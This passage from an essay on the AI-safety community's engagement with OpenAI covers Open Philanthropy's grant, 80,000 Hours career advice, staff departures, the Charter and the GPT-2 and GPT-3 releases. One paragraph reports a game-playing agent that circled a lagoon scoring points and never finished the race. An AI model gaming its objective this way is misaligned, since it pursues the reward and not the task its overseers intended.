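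Hoffman found the entrance-fee explanation mostly plausible, but not an alternative to his own. OpenAI would gain Karnofsky's time, which was valuable to it and a loss to Open Philanthropy. He refused to consider explanations that relied on secret plans, because anyone can claim to have them, and people were already confidently attributing incompatible ones to Open Philanthropy. The idea that nobody else could absorb the money contradicted Open Philanthropy's statement that most of the benefit would come from the partnership. He found it striking that so many defences of the grant assumed somebody was misleading the public about it.

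The blogger also objected that Hoffman treated status as the only thing being traded, and Hoffman conceded that it wasn't. He would have seen no hidden drawback if OpenAI had just invited Karnofsky to give advice. But OpenAI had taken a donation and made the donor a director, and even a token donation suggested to Hoffman that OpenAI valued the donor's visible support.

That inference is too quick, because an ordinary wish for money explains most of the deal. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy to ask for money for safety research, and the grant covered a large part of its running costs. Another commenter suggested that the three years might be a trial. If it went well, Open Philanthropy could continue giving $10 million a year or more, bringing the total above $30 million. That prospect was a real incentive in 2017, but it was worth much less after OpenAI accepted $1 billion from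 Microsoft in 2019.

### Legitimacy for a lab or for safety research

The grant may have given OpenAI an endorsement, even if OpenAI never asked for one. The best evidence is how Open Philanthropy treated MIRI. When it gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it decided against a larger sum partly because it had made few grants in the field and a larger one might signal a stronger endorsement than it intended. So Open Philanthropy already believed that outsiders would treat the size of a grant as a measure of its approval. A few months later it gave OpenAI sixty times as much, and its published case for the grant didn't mention the risk of endorsing OpenAI too strongly.

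That case did mention legitimacy, but as something Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to bring to safety research. Hoffman and Open Philanthropy could both be right because they had different audiences in mind. A machine-learning professor in 2017 who admired OpenAI and had never heard of Open Philanthropy might have thought better of safety research if OpenAI worked on it. A young effective altruist who trusted Open Philanthropy and knew little about OpenAI might have thought better of OpenAI if Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million. The grant could have both effects, and whether it did more good than harm would depend on how large each was and what people did as a result.

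One commenter on Hoffman's post couldn't think of any friend or stranger online who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. Aceso Under Glass asked whether OpenAI needed help with its image, given that it had famous founders and was getting all the researchers it wanted. This is a strong objection to the idea that the grant improved OpenAI's image with the general public or the AI industry, where Musk's name counted for far more than Karnofsky's.

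Hoffman replied that he was less worried about people who had already thought about AI safety than about someone who came to the subject "a year from now". That person would see OpenAI listed among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants and take this as an endorsement. They would also see that Open Philanthropy was the default place for effective altruists to give money, that it funded MIRI and the other safety groups, and that none of those groups had spoken out clearly about OpenAI's problems. They would conclude that everyone had independently agreed with the endorsement, even if the groups were quiet because they shared a funder.

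This mechanism is believable, and the absence of converts in April 2017 doesn't count against it, since the grant was only weeks old. But Hoffman's prediction is hard to check. In February 2018, ten months after his post, OpenAI announced that it was broadening its base of funders and named Jaan Tallinn among its new donors. Tallinn was the kind of person whose support Hoffman expected OpenAI to attract, but he had been investing in AI labs for years and already knew the people involved, so he had little need of Open Philanthropy's opinion to form his own.

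In its full announcement, Open Philanthropy also disclosed facts that should have made a careful reader discount its endorsement. Its two advisers at OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These connections gave Open Philanthropy better information about OpenAI but also made its judgement less independent. Newcomers who heard only that a careful funder had given OpenAI $30 million could not take this into account.

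To separate the two effects, an investigator would need to know who trusted whom before the grant. The most direct evidence would be surveys asking new recruits and donors why they chose OpenAI. If people who already followed Open Philanthropy became more interested in OpenAI after March 2017, but not in DeepMind, which received no such grant, that would support Hoffman. If machine-learning researchers with no connection to the funder started working on safety and cited OpenAI's example as their reason, that would support Open Philanthropy. Counting safety papers wouldn't be enough, because Amodei and others had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* nine months before the grant and interest was probably rising anyway.

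Neither Hoffman nor Open Philanthropy produced evidence of this kind. Open Philanthropy's plan for reviewing the grant included no question about whether the grant had raised the standing of safety research, even though doing so was one of its main reasons for wanting a partnership with a lab.

### Comparing the grants

Hoffman thought the grant also lowered the standing of the other groups that Open Philanthropy supported, because $30 million was "just large enough" to make their grants look small. When someone on LessWrong asked how that would help OpenAI, the answer was that a grant of the usual size would have made OpenAI look like one more applicant.

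| Recipient | Date | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 | |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million | $10 million |
| All other AI safety grants, by Hoffman's count | To April 2017 | Less than $30 million | |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3.75 million | $1.25 million |

Hoffman didn't publish the list behind his count, so the third row gives only an upper limit. A commenter on his blog was pretty sure that several people on the discussion site Hacker News had called the OpenAI grant a slap in the face to MIRI. The commenter couldn't link to the remarks, which moderators or the writers seemed to have removed. If the commenter remembered correctly, some people treated the grant amounts as a ranking.

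The difference also had more ordinary causes. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that MIRI mostly did mathematics, while OpenAI had to build software and compete for machine-learning researchers, who were then extremely expensive. MIRI was also small. Open Philanthropy intended its October 2017 grant to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget, so the whole budget must have been around $2.5 million. Three years of that budget would have come to about $7.5 million, a quarter of what Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI.

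Someone in the same discussion asked why, if money wasn't scarce and AI risk was so important, Open Philanthropy didn't just give MIRI as much as it could use. Open Philanthropy's reasons were that it doubted the value of MIRI's research and didn't like to supply too large a share of any organisation's income. These reasons explain why MIRI got less, but not why OpenAI should get $30 million, since Open Philanthropy could have kept the remainder until better opportunities appeared.

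Aceso Under Glass sympathised with people who felt that MIRI had been cheated. They had worried about AI before it was fashionable and had suffered a lot socially for it. Now that the subject was becoming respectable, the money was going to newcomers who had dismissed it three years earlier. The blogger thought this was painful but almost irrelevant to which group would do more to prevent a disaster, since charming latecomers might be more effective. Hoffman replied that fairness and effectiveness were logically separate but closely related in practice, because people who worried about AI early had reasons of their own, while latecomers might be following fashion and might leave when it changed.

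Another commenter guessed that Open Philanthropy might want some distance from MIRI because it thought MIRI's abrasive manner put off capable researchers. Larger grants to more conventional groups could then help make safety research respectable, even if MIRI did the most valuable work. If the guess was right, Open Philanthropy was deliberately using grants to signal who deserved respect, which is close to what Hoffman had accused it of.

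Hoffman had also argued that OpenAI would draw money and attention away from groups working directly on alignment. That October, six months after his post, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a grant seven and a half times as large as its previous one. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy didn't pay for its OpenAI grant by cutting MIRI's funding.

It is weaker evidence against his wider claim, which was about all donors. A donor who would have supported MIRI might have decided that OpenAI was now taking care of the problem, and MIRI might have received even more if OpenAI hadn't existed. A proper test would compare what other donors gave to alignment groups before and after OpenAI's launch, and estimate what they would have given without it. Even the before-and-after comparison would need records from many private donors.

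Open Philanthropy said it increased its support for MIRI mainly because of a favourable review of some of MIRI's research. But it had also made several more grants in the field since 2016, so it was less worried that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI. The $30 million grant to OpenAI was by far the largest of these, and may have made it easier to support MIRI by making a $3.75 million grant look modest.

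### Karnofsky's defence

In an interview published on 3 January 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky how he thought about grants that might do harm, and gave the OpenAI grant as an example (Patel, 2023, *Holden Karnofsky*). By then Karnofsky had left OpenAI's board, and Daniela Amodei, now his wife, had helped found its rival Anthropic.

Karnofsky answered on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Open Philanthropy tries hard to understand the possible harm before any large decision and goes ahead if the benefits still seem larger. He accepted that OpenAI had contributed a lot to AI progress and to the excitement about it, and that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he didn't accept that OpenAI had been harmful overall. He said it had set some important precedents, and guessed that without it, a company less interested in the risks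 would have been doing similar work.

This is a better defence of OpenAI than of the grant. Even if OpenAI was more careful than the company that would have taken its place, it could still have been better for OpenAI to grow more slowly, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to give an existing lab more money. Karnofsky recognised the difference and said that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He said this had brought benefits but didn't name a decision that had changed. Open Philanthropy had said in 2017 that it would look for concrete differences in OpenAI's activities, so an example would have been far more persuasive, though confidentiality may have prevented him from giving one.

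### Withdrawing an endorsement

Some organisations lend their names to a project and later withdraw them. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft set up the Partnership on AI in 2016 to discuss good practice with researchers and campaigners. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, joined hoping to change how the companies behaved. It resigned in October 2020, saying publicly that it hadn't seen the partnership change the companies' attitudes and that groups like itself had a shrinking role in it. If Access Now had stayed, the partnership could have kept pointing to a critic among its members.

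Access Now's experience is weak evidence about whether Karnofsky had influence, because a director with a vote and weekly visits has far more access than one member of a large discussion forum. But it shows how an outsider can address Hoffman's worry. An organisation that decides it is providing credibility and getting nothing back can leave and say why, so that newcomers no longer mistake its membership for approval.

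Karnofsky would have found this much harder. He could have resigned, but his duty of confidentiality might have stopped him from explaining why, and Open Philanthropy couldn't recover money OpenAI had already spent. He would also have lost his place at a lab he thought might be extraordinarily important. The more he valued the seat, the worse OpenAI would have had to behave before he gave it up, and until then outsiders would have kept treating his presence as a sign that OpenAI was responsibly run.

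## Did sending safety-minded people to the labs reduce risk or add to it?

Many young researchers had to decide whether to work at an AGI lab. A job at OpenAI or DeepMind offered powerful computers, able colleagues and perhaps some say in how the lab behaved. Taking one also gave the lab another skilled employee. 80,000 Hours encouraged people who could get such a job to take it.

### What 80,000 Hours advised

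Robert Wiblin, the research director of 80,000 Hours, interviewed Dario Amodei at OpenAI's office for the 80,000 Hours podcast (*Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, 2017). At the end, Wiblin told listeners that 80,000 Hours was coaching people to get jobs at places like OpenAI. He said these jobs were among the highest-impact roles anyone could take, if they were able to do them.

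The next year's episodes were more practical. *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) opened with the steps for joining Leike at DeepMind: taking the harder courses in computer science and mathematics, publishing a paper before applying for a PhD, finding a supervisor with plenty of time, and going to the main conferences.

In September 2018, *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research* (80,000 Hours, 2018) announced an article that 80,000 Hours thought might be its most important of the year. For AI policy, the organisation suggested jobs at DeepMind or OpenAI, especially on policy teams or in other influential positions. For alignment research, it listed the two labs alongside university centres in Montreal, Oxford and Berkeley. It had advised more than 100 people on that path, and several already worked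 at one of these places.

The policy guidance came with a warning that readers should choose this path only if they were convinced that long-term AI safety mattered. They also needed excellent judgement, because they could easily do harm by accident. This is sensible advice about character, but even a recruit with excellent judgement makes the lab more capable.

That November, *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) described a faster way into the labs. Daniel Ziegler had dropped out of a machine-learning PhD at Stanford, spent six weeks preparing for OpenAI's interview, and got a job as an engineer on its safety team. He had made a list of 50 important papers, read one or two a day, and reproduced a handful of them, sometimes programming for 12 hours a day. Ziegler and his fellow guest Catherine Olsson, who had moved from OpenAI to Google Brain, expected that others could do the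 same, and Olsson wrote a step-by-step guide for them.

### Why researchers took the jobs

Amodei told Wiblin that he had joined OpenAI around July 2016 because it had talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside ongoing AI research. He said OpenAI as an institution believed that safety researchers had to be at the forefront of AI, where they would understand the systems better and be better placed to build safety into whatever the lab finally made.

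One of his examples supports the claim about understanding. OpenAI's Universe software let an AI program play many online games. In one of them, a boat race, the program was supposed to finish quickly, but it scored points by hitting targets along the way. It found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there without ever finishing the race. People who feared AI had described this kind of failure in the abstract for years, and researchers could now study a real case. But a university team could have found the same fault in a similar program, so the example supports experimenting on real systems more strongly than it supports working at the lab with the most powerful ones.

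The claim about building safety into the final product depends on whether the lab would be the one to build AGI and whether its managers would listen to the safety team, and an applicant couldn't know either. In July 2017 OpenAI had about 55 staff, and Amodei counted three or four doing technical safety work, or 5% to 7%. He said most colleagues thought the dangers were worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on them yet. He and Paul Christiano were trying to persuade them by publishing examples of such work. Some were convinced, while others saw the examples as ordinary machine learning with no clear connection to AGI.

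Amodei claimed one effect on the labs' conduct and, unlike Karnofsky, gave a specific example. The joint project with DeepMind, in which people's ratings steered a system's learning, was partly an attempt to get the two organisations working together. He thought that friendships between their staff made conflict less likely, and that his efforts had caused things to happen that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Leike, at DeepMind, told Wiblin that he wanted the two labs to work together more closely. If the collaboration made each lab less afraid of the other winning, the race model implies that it reduced the risk. Amodei may not have needed a job at OpenAI to bring it about, though, since he had already known some of DeepMind's founders for a while.

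Ziegler chose OpenAI over an offer from MIRI. After about four months there, he said that most of the organisation was trying to push AI forward, while the safety team was trying to harness those advances to make aligned systems. On this description, the safety team depended on progress it didn't direct.

Employment had an advantage over board seats and grants, because a worried engineer could apply for a job even at a lab that had no seat for outsiders. Olsson, for example, worked on a Google Brain team that studied how tiny changes to an image can make an AI system misidentify it. She thought people would have to solve such problems before they could rely on powerful systems. Amodei also named Chris Olah as a Google Brain researcher who thought about safety. This doesn't fit well with Jaan Tallinn's remark in 2019 that Google Brain had no safety researchers.

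### How a lab changes the people it hires

OpenAI's introduction of GPT-3 in May 2020 made people ask again whether the lab was doing more harm than good. On 11 August, a LessWrong user asked whether OpenAI's work would unintentionally increase existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). The most useful answer about staff came from Vaniver, a former MIRI employee who knew some people at OpenAI but claimed little inside information.

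Vaniver began by asking what OpenAI should be compared with. The alternative could be a world without OpenAI or its employees, or one where the employees all found jobs elsewhere, and these comparisons can give opposite answers. The questioner chose a world without OpenAI but with its researchers. In that world, Amodei might still be at Google, so OpenAI gets credit only for what he couldn't have done there.

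Vaniver thought OpenAI mattered mainly through its effects on the people it hired, and on those it didn't hire:

- Resources: Dr. Light's research makes AI safer and Dr. Wily's makes it more dangerous. Giving Light money and computing power helps, and giving them to Wily does harm. But if OpenAI turns Wily away, he may get just as much from another employer.
- Direction-shifting: some researchers have clever ideas and don't much mind what they are used for. An employer can point them at detecting cancer instead of guiding missiles. They may also be happy to delay publishing a model if a manager asks them to.
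- Osmosis: many researchers think hard about technical problems and pick up their political opinions from colleagues. Whether they want the benefits of AI to be widely shared may depend on whom they have lunch with.

Vaniver was unsure of the net effect, but concluded that people who take safety seriously should consider working at OpenAI, especially on teams whose work clearly reduces existential risk. Vaniver estimated that the share of technical staff working on the risks was larger at OpenAI than at DeepMind, but smaller than at MIRI.

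Someone could think OpenAI harmful and still follow this advice, expecting to make the lab less so by joining. But osmosis can also change the safety-minded recruit, which Vaniver didn't discuss. If four people in a group of 55 worry about alignment and the rest are excited about making AI more powerful, the four are more likely to hear their colleagues' opinions at lunch than the colleagues are to hear theirs. The questioner thought osmosis was the most clearly positive of the three effects, but wanted to know how much safety featured in OpenAI's culture.

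Ben Pace gave a mixed answer to the same question. He thought OpenAI seemed to be trying to reach AGI as fast as possible, and by a different route from DeepMind's, so in some possible futures it was bringing AGI closer. He also expected to disagree substantially with its leaders about what the alignment problem was. But he was impressed by its care over releases and its decision to limit its investors' profits. He believed Christiano and Olah, who had since moved to OpenAI, got more engineers and support there than they probably would have had elsewhere. He said his opinion could easily change.

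Pace's remark about Christiano and Olah is the best evidence in the discussion that the lab's resources helped alignment, but it concerns two established researchers with their own ideas. A new engineer on the safety team would get the same computers but much less freedom in how to use them. The opinions in the discussion were also skewed because, as Vaniver pointed out, the people who knew OpenAI best had the most reason to be careful about what they said.

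### What the labs gained from their safety staff

The critics' simplest complaint is that alignment research improves products. In the joint OpenAI and DeepMind project, the system learned to predict which of two short video clips a person would prefer, and practised until its own behaviour scored well on that prediction. The researchers needed only a few hundred of these choices, or about half an hour of a person's time, to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is very difficult to specify in a formula.

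Leike said the work was useful in the short term for tasks that had been difficult to teach before, and he hoped that in the longer term it was a small step towards teaching an AGI what people value. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei thought the research most valuable for safety was also substantially valuable for solving current problems. He considered this an advantage because researchers could test their ideas on existing systems. He told Wiblin that he wasn't trying to slow AI down and that his work might even speed it up, though probably only a little.

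A method that helps both safety and sales can still be worth having. But the safety researcher who invents it has to count its effect on sales too, particularly if selling a more useful system pays for the lab's next, larger one.

Safety researchers also improve a lab's reputation. A newcomer who learns that respected alignment researchers work at OpenAI may decide that the lab is responsible, much as Hoffman expected newcomers to react to Open Philanthropy's grant. Researchers also said some reassuring things. Leike regretted that the field was stuck with the name "AI safety" because it implied that other AI research was unsafe, which he said was not true. Hoffman would have disagreed. Listeners had more reason to believe a denial from a safety researcher than from the lab's management. Nobody measured how many people joined a lab for these reasons.

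Hoffman also objected to the order of the work. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he recalled that the people who first raised the alarm wanted work on alignment before anyone rushed to make AI more powerful. The career advice asked newcomers to start with machine learning. Amodei advised anyone, even a 17-year-old, to reproduce as many published models as possible, because such work would make up more than half of the job. Amodei had good reason to recommend this, since he wanted safety researchers to understand the systems they were trying to make safe. But the same training also prepares people to make AI more powerful, and recruits who lose interest in alignment keep their machine-learning skills.

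80,000 Hours presented transferable skills as a benefit of training for safety work. Its summary of the Amodei interview promised readers excellent opportunities elsewhere in machine learning if they decided against safety work, and Amodei mentioned someone who had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla. Such options are reassuring for someone planning a career, but critics feared them because a programme for training alignment researchers would also train capabilities researchers.

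The most prominent case is Amodei. According to his LinkedIn profile, he led OpenAI's safety team from 2016 to 2018, then became the lab's research director and later its vice-president of research, and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. 80,000 Hours had interviewed him as a guide to careers in AI safety, and within a year or so he was leading the lab's best-known capabilities research. A supporter could still say it is better for someone who understands the dangers to direct the most powerful research.

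Impressive results also attract people to the field. The LessWrong questioner worried that a young student might see GPT-3, find it "really cool" and go into capabilities research without thinking much about safety. Another participant answered that a lab needs a striking demonstration before people will treat it as an authority, and that OpenAI was using its authority to make discussion of AI safety normal. Both effects are plausible. The same demonstration could persuade one student to work on alignment and ten to build larger models, but the discussion included no survey of students to show the actual proportion.

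### Who would take the job otherwise?

David Manheim pointed out in the August discussion that a researcher whom OpenAI doesn't hire works somewhere else. The same is true of every job at a lab, so an applicant deciding whether to join has to compare more than one person's career. A worked example with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

Suppose that a year of alignment research adds 10 points of safety and a year of capabilities research subtracts 10. OpenAI offers Anna a job that mixes the two. If she spent 20% of her time on capabilities research, her year would add 6 points (8 − 2), but at 80% it would subtract 6 (2 − 8). The effect on the lab's work also depends on whom it would hire if she refused.

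| Anna's time on capabilities | Nobody else suitable | Someone just like Anna | Someone who does only capabilities research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +6 | 0 | +16 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| 80% | −6 | 0 | +4 |

The last column illustrates a common argument for joining. Even if Anna spends 80% of her time making AI more powerful, she does 4 points of good because Ben, the other candidate, would have spent all of his time doing that.

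But the table leaves out what happens outside the lab. If Anna takes the job, Ben may do the same capabilities research for Google. In that case his work subtracts 10 points whether or not she joins OpenAI, and her decision changes only her own work. If she would otherwise have done full-time alignment research at MIRI or a university, she gives up 10 points to do a job worth 6, a net loss of 4. If she would otherwise have written software for a bank, the net gain is 6.

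So an alignment researcher can't justify moving to a lab just by saying somebody worse would have taken the job. She also needs a reason to think her work is more valuable there, which is why Amodei's claim about the forefront of AI matters. Suppose OpenAI's computers, and the chance to build safety into its final system, make Anna's alignment research twice as valuable. If she spends 20% of her time on capabilities research, her year is worth 16 − 2 = 14 points, more than the 10 she would have produced elsewhere. If she spends 50%, it is worth 10 − 5 = 5, and she should stay where she is. She breaks even when capabilities research takes a third of her time.

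This limit remains even if capabilities research does little harm. It rises only to about 45% if a year of that research does 2 points of harm instead of 10, because Anna still isn't spending those hours on alignment.

The interviews contain some evidence about which column of the table was realistic. Amodei said that many people were passionate about safety, but that people with a very strong background in machine learning were scarce. OpenAI would not lower its standards for safety recruits, so if Anna was exceptionally good, the job might have stayed empty without her, as in the column where nobody else is suitable. But Ziegler's six weeks of preparation suggest that more people could qualify than Amodei implied. Because OpenAI also required a deep interest in safety, the next candidate for its safety team would probably have cared about safety too. That is close to the column where Anna's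 decision makes no difference to the lab.

The fear that somebody careless would otherwise take the job applies least to the safety teams, where 80,000 Hours most clearly wanted people to work. It applies much more to ordinary research jobs, which the lab would otherwise fill with people who had never thought about alignment. But most of the work in those jobs is capabilities research, and a junior employee who cares about safety has little power to change it.

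### The departures of December 2020

In 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that he wanted to stay at OpenAI and keep doing research until somebody built AGI. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that he was leaving. It credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting its research direction with Ilya Sutskever. He and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a new project, which they expected to focus more on research and less on products. OpenAI described the parting as friendly, while NDTV later attributed it to differences of vision.

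More than a handful of people left OpenAI that winter. In *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion of the announcement, people used social media and LinkedIn to compile a list that included Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Daniela Amodei and Amanda Askell, who had written about cooperation between labs.

Participants returned to the August question. One wrote that the departures of Amodei, Olah and Clark made them view OpenAI's effect on AI risk more negatively, and that they were most uncertain about what would happen to Christiano and his team. Someone replied that Christiano had announced the day before that he had left too. The next commenter asked what alignment research remained at OpenAI and whether it would affect the lab's AGI research.

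That was a reasonable response for anyone whose good opinion of OpenAI rested on these people. Pace had praised OpenAI's support for Christiano and Olah, and both left within about six months. They may have made lasting changes there, but outsiders could see little of this in January 2021.

The departures are weaker evidence about the total risk. OpenAI had lost the leader of its GPT-3 work as well as some of its alignment researchers, so its capabilities research may have suffered too. The people who left also kept working on AI. A later commenter estimated that 90% of those discussed in the thread were working at Anthropic, as one would expect from Manheim's point. Whether their move made anyone safer depends on what they did there and on how the two labs affected each other.

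OpenAI also found a replacement. Someone in the discussion pointed out that its new head of alignment would be Jan Leike, who less than three years earlier had told 80,000 Hours' listeners how to join him at DeepMind.

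## Could people inside a lab delay research or releases?

Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020, but supporters of engagement had hoped that insiders could do more by staying. An insider might persuade a lab to keep a method unpublished, delay a model's release, slow its research, or stop when AGI was close. An insider's power over each decision depended on their position.

| Decision | Director | Employee | Adviser |
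|---|---|---|---|
| What to publish | Can vote for a general policy | Writes the papers and can argue for leaving things out | Can comment if asked |
| When to release a model | Can press managers to wait | Tests the model and can warn about misuse | Can comment if asked |
| How fast to push research | Votes on funding and company structure | Can refuse a project or resign | Very little |
| Whether to stop near the end | Votes, but needs a majority | Can threaten to resign with others | Very little |

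Boards rarely discuss individual papers or experiments, so a director such as Karnofsky had power mainly over large, infrequent decisions. Employees had more say in daily work, though most had joined because they wanted to do that work. An adviser could only try to persuade the people making the decisions.

### The OpenAI Charter

In its Charter, which Timelines Wiki dates to 9 April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future. Sutskever had told Musk this privately two years earlier.

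OpenAI also claimed that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This made it difficult for an insider to argue for slower research, since they would be asking the lab to give up the position it believed it needed to be effective.

Nine days later, Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, presented the Charter to a committee of the US House of Representatives (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2018). He told the committee that shared norms could make a big difference without hard laws. He cited researchers who had exposed biases in AI systems, after which the companies running them had usually made substantive changes. He also cited the AI Now Institute, which had worked with communities affected by automated decisions and written recommendations for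 public agencies.

These examples count against the Charter's claim, since none of those people needed to build the world's most powerful AI. A more convincing, narrower claim is that outsiders can find faults in a system people already use, but only insiders know about a dangerous system before its release.

OpenAI pledged in its Charter to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. A lab that believes its rival will step aside can use more of its lead to take precautions.

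### Could the promise bind anyone?

OpenAI would decide for itself whether another project was value-aligned. In 2018 the most likely beneficiary of the promise was DeepMind, and OpenAI's founders had written only months earlier that they feared Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship. If they still feared this, they could have kept competing with DeepMind without breaking the promise.

The trigger was also a difficult thing to estimate. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, reported that OpenAI's staff voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half of them bet on its arriving within 15 years. Suppose the chance is 50% over 15 years and is the same in each year. The chance for any two years is then

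1 − 0.5^(2/15) ≈ 9%.

OpenAI would step aside only if the estimate rose from 9% to more than 50%. The 9% was for AGI built by anyone, so the figure for a single rival would be lower. If progress were gradual, staff might notice the rise in time. In a hard takeoff, the rival could finish before anyone at OpenAI agreed that its chance had passed 50%.

OpenAI gave the Charter more legal force in March 2019, when it created OpenAI LP, a company controlled by the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) said the company's main duty was to the Charter's aims. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came first, even if it cost them their entire financial stake. OpenAI repeated that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if investors received nothing.

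These agreements left the investors who signed them little ground to object if OpenAI gave up profits to help a rival, but did not entitle the rival to that help. No other lab had a contract with OpenAI, and the Charter left the specifics to future agreements.

The nonprofit's directors had the strongest formal power to carry out the promise. Of the eight directors in March 2019, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI, while Karnofsky, Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley did not. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

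Stepping aside for a rival would surely be such a conflict. If the three directors who were employees had stakes and the other five did not, Karnofsky would need two allies to win the vote. If all eight could vote, he would need four. But Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation had invested in the company, and OpenAI's announcement left unclear whether that counted as a stake for him.

The promise also had some informal force. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), summarising Hao's report, said the Charter had an almost religious status in the lab, which tied pay to how well staff followed it. Leaders who openly broke the promise might therefore have lost the researchers they depended on. But staff could have accepted their leaders' judgement that no rival qualified.

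OpenAI was free to replace its principles, and in April 2026 it published five new ones. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reported that the new principles left out the promise to step aside. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, Altman still accepted that OpenAI might need to work with other AGI projects on safety before going further. The original promise was still on the Charter page that June, when OpenAI (2026) described the five newer principles as the guide to its work.

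### Withholding GPT-2

Clark had told Congress that developers should think twice before releasing something that others could easily misuse. OpenAI followed this advice ten months later, on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version. The model could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam.

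OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages. The first version had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August. On 5 November OpenAI released the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, explaining that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Many machine-learning researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to delay releasing the full model. They complained that outsiders could not check it and that OpenAI was frightening the press to get attention. A Reddit user jokingly asked whether to withhold a model trained on MNIST, a beginner's exercise in recognising handwritten digits. One effective altruist agreed with the delay but thought that OpenAI had presented the model as too powerful to release, and that this was a poor way to become a trusted authority on safety.

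The staged release delayed access to OpenAI's model but did little to slow research elsewhere. OpenAI withheld the finished model while publishing a paper on how it worked and how well it performed. Spammers without machine-learning skills had to wait, but rival labs could learn immediately that a larger model trained on more text gave much better results.

Even the delay to misuse was shorter than OpenAI's timetable suggests. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy of the full-sized GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. A lab can therefore delay access only until somebody else can afford to build the same model, about six months in GPT-2's case.

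GPT-2 is still the best evidence from the period that a lab would hold back a model for safety reasons, but it is weaker evidence that worried insiders caused the delay. Miles Brundage and Clark, who both worked on policy at OpenAI, helped to plan the release, but OpenAI's leaders had expected since 2016 to become less open. OpenAI also gave up little by waiting, because it had no product and no customers.

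OpenAI and its former staff later disagreed about the lesson of the GPT-2 episode. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage accused the company of "rewriting history" in a blog post about its approach to safety. He thought the post encouraged OpenAI to release models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Altman wrote in 2026 that, in hindsight, the fears about GPT-2 were overblown, but he credited the episode with starting OpenAI's policy of releasing systems gradually.

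The lack of a disaster doesn't show that the delay was a mistake. If OpenAI thought there was a 5% chance of serious misuse, there would probably be no disaster whatever it did, but delaying a few months to find out could still be sensible.

### Selling access to GPT-3

OpenAI handled its next model, GPT-3, differently. It described the model in a paper in May 2020 and began offering access in June, but only through an interface. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's reply, so they never had a copy of the model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2.

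Offering GPT-3 through an interface let insiders control its use after release. OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the model or withdraw a feature that turned out to be dangerous, whereas it could not take back GPT-2 once it had released it. Safety staff therefore no longer had to foresee every problem before the first release.

The interface also gave OpenAI something to sell. OpenAI openly gave both safety and revenue as reasons for choosing it, and because both favoured the interface, we can't tell from that choice which mattered more. A better test would be a case where they conflicted, such as a safety team asking managers to cut off a profitable customer. Paying customers make a long delay more expensive than it was for GPT-2, so the interface may make a lab less willing to wait, even though it also lets the lab correct mistakes.

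OpenAI published its method in this case too. Every well-funded competitor could learn from the paper that making a language model 100 times larger had produced new abilities, and OpenAI could not undo that by placing restrictions on its customers.

### The capped-profit company and Microsoft

OpenAI said it created the 2019 company because it had decided to "scale much faster" than it originally planned. It expected to invest billions of dollars in computing, staff and supercomputers. OpenAI later disclosed that Musk, who had already left its board, told its leaders in December 2018 to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

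The company was a compromise between a nonprofit and an ordinary business. Investors and employees could make a profit up to a limit, and anything more would belong to the nonprofit. For the first investors the limit was 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* reports that Microsoft's return was capped at 100 times that sum, or $100 billion, and that it got no seat on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a newsletter summary of Hao's report, noted that critics considered the 100-fold limit a ploy to raise expectations. Their complaint is reasonable, because a $100 billion cap does little to reduce the pressure to earn the first $10 billion.

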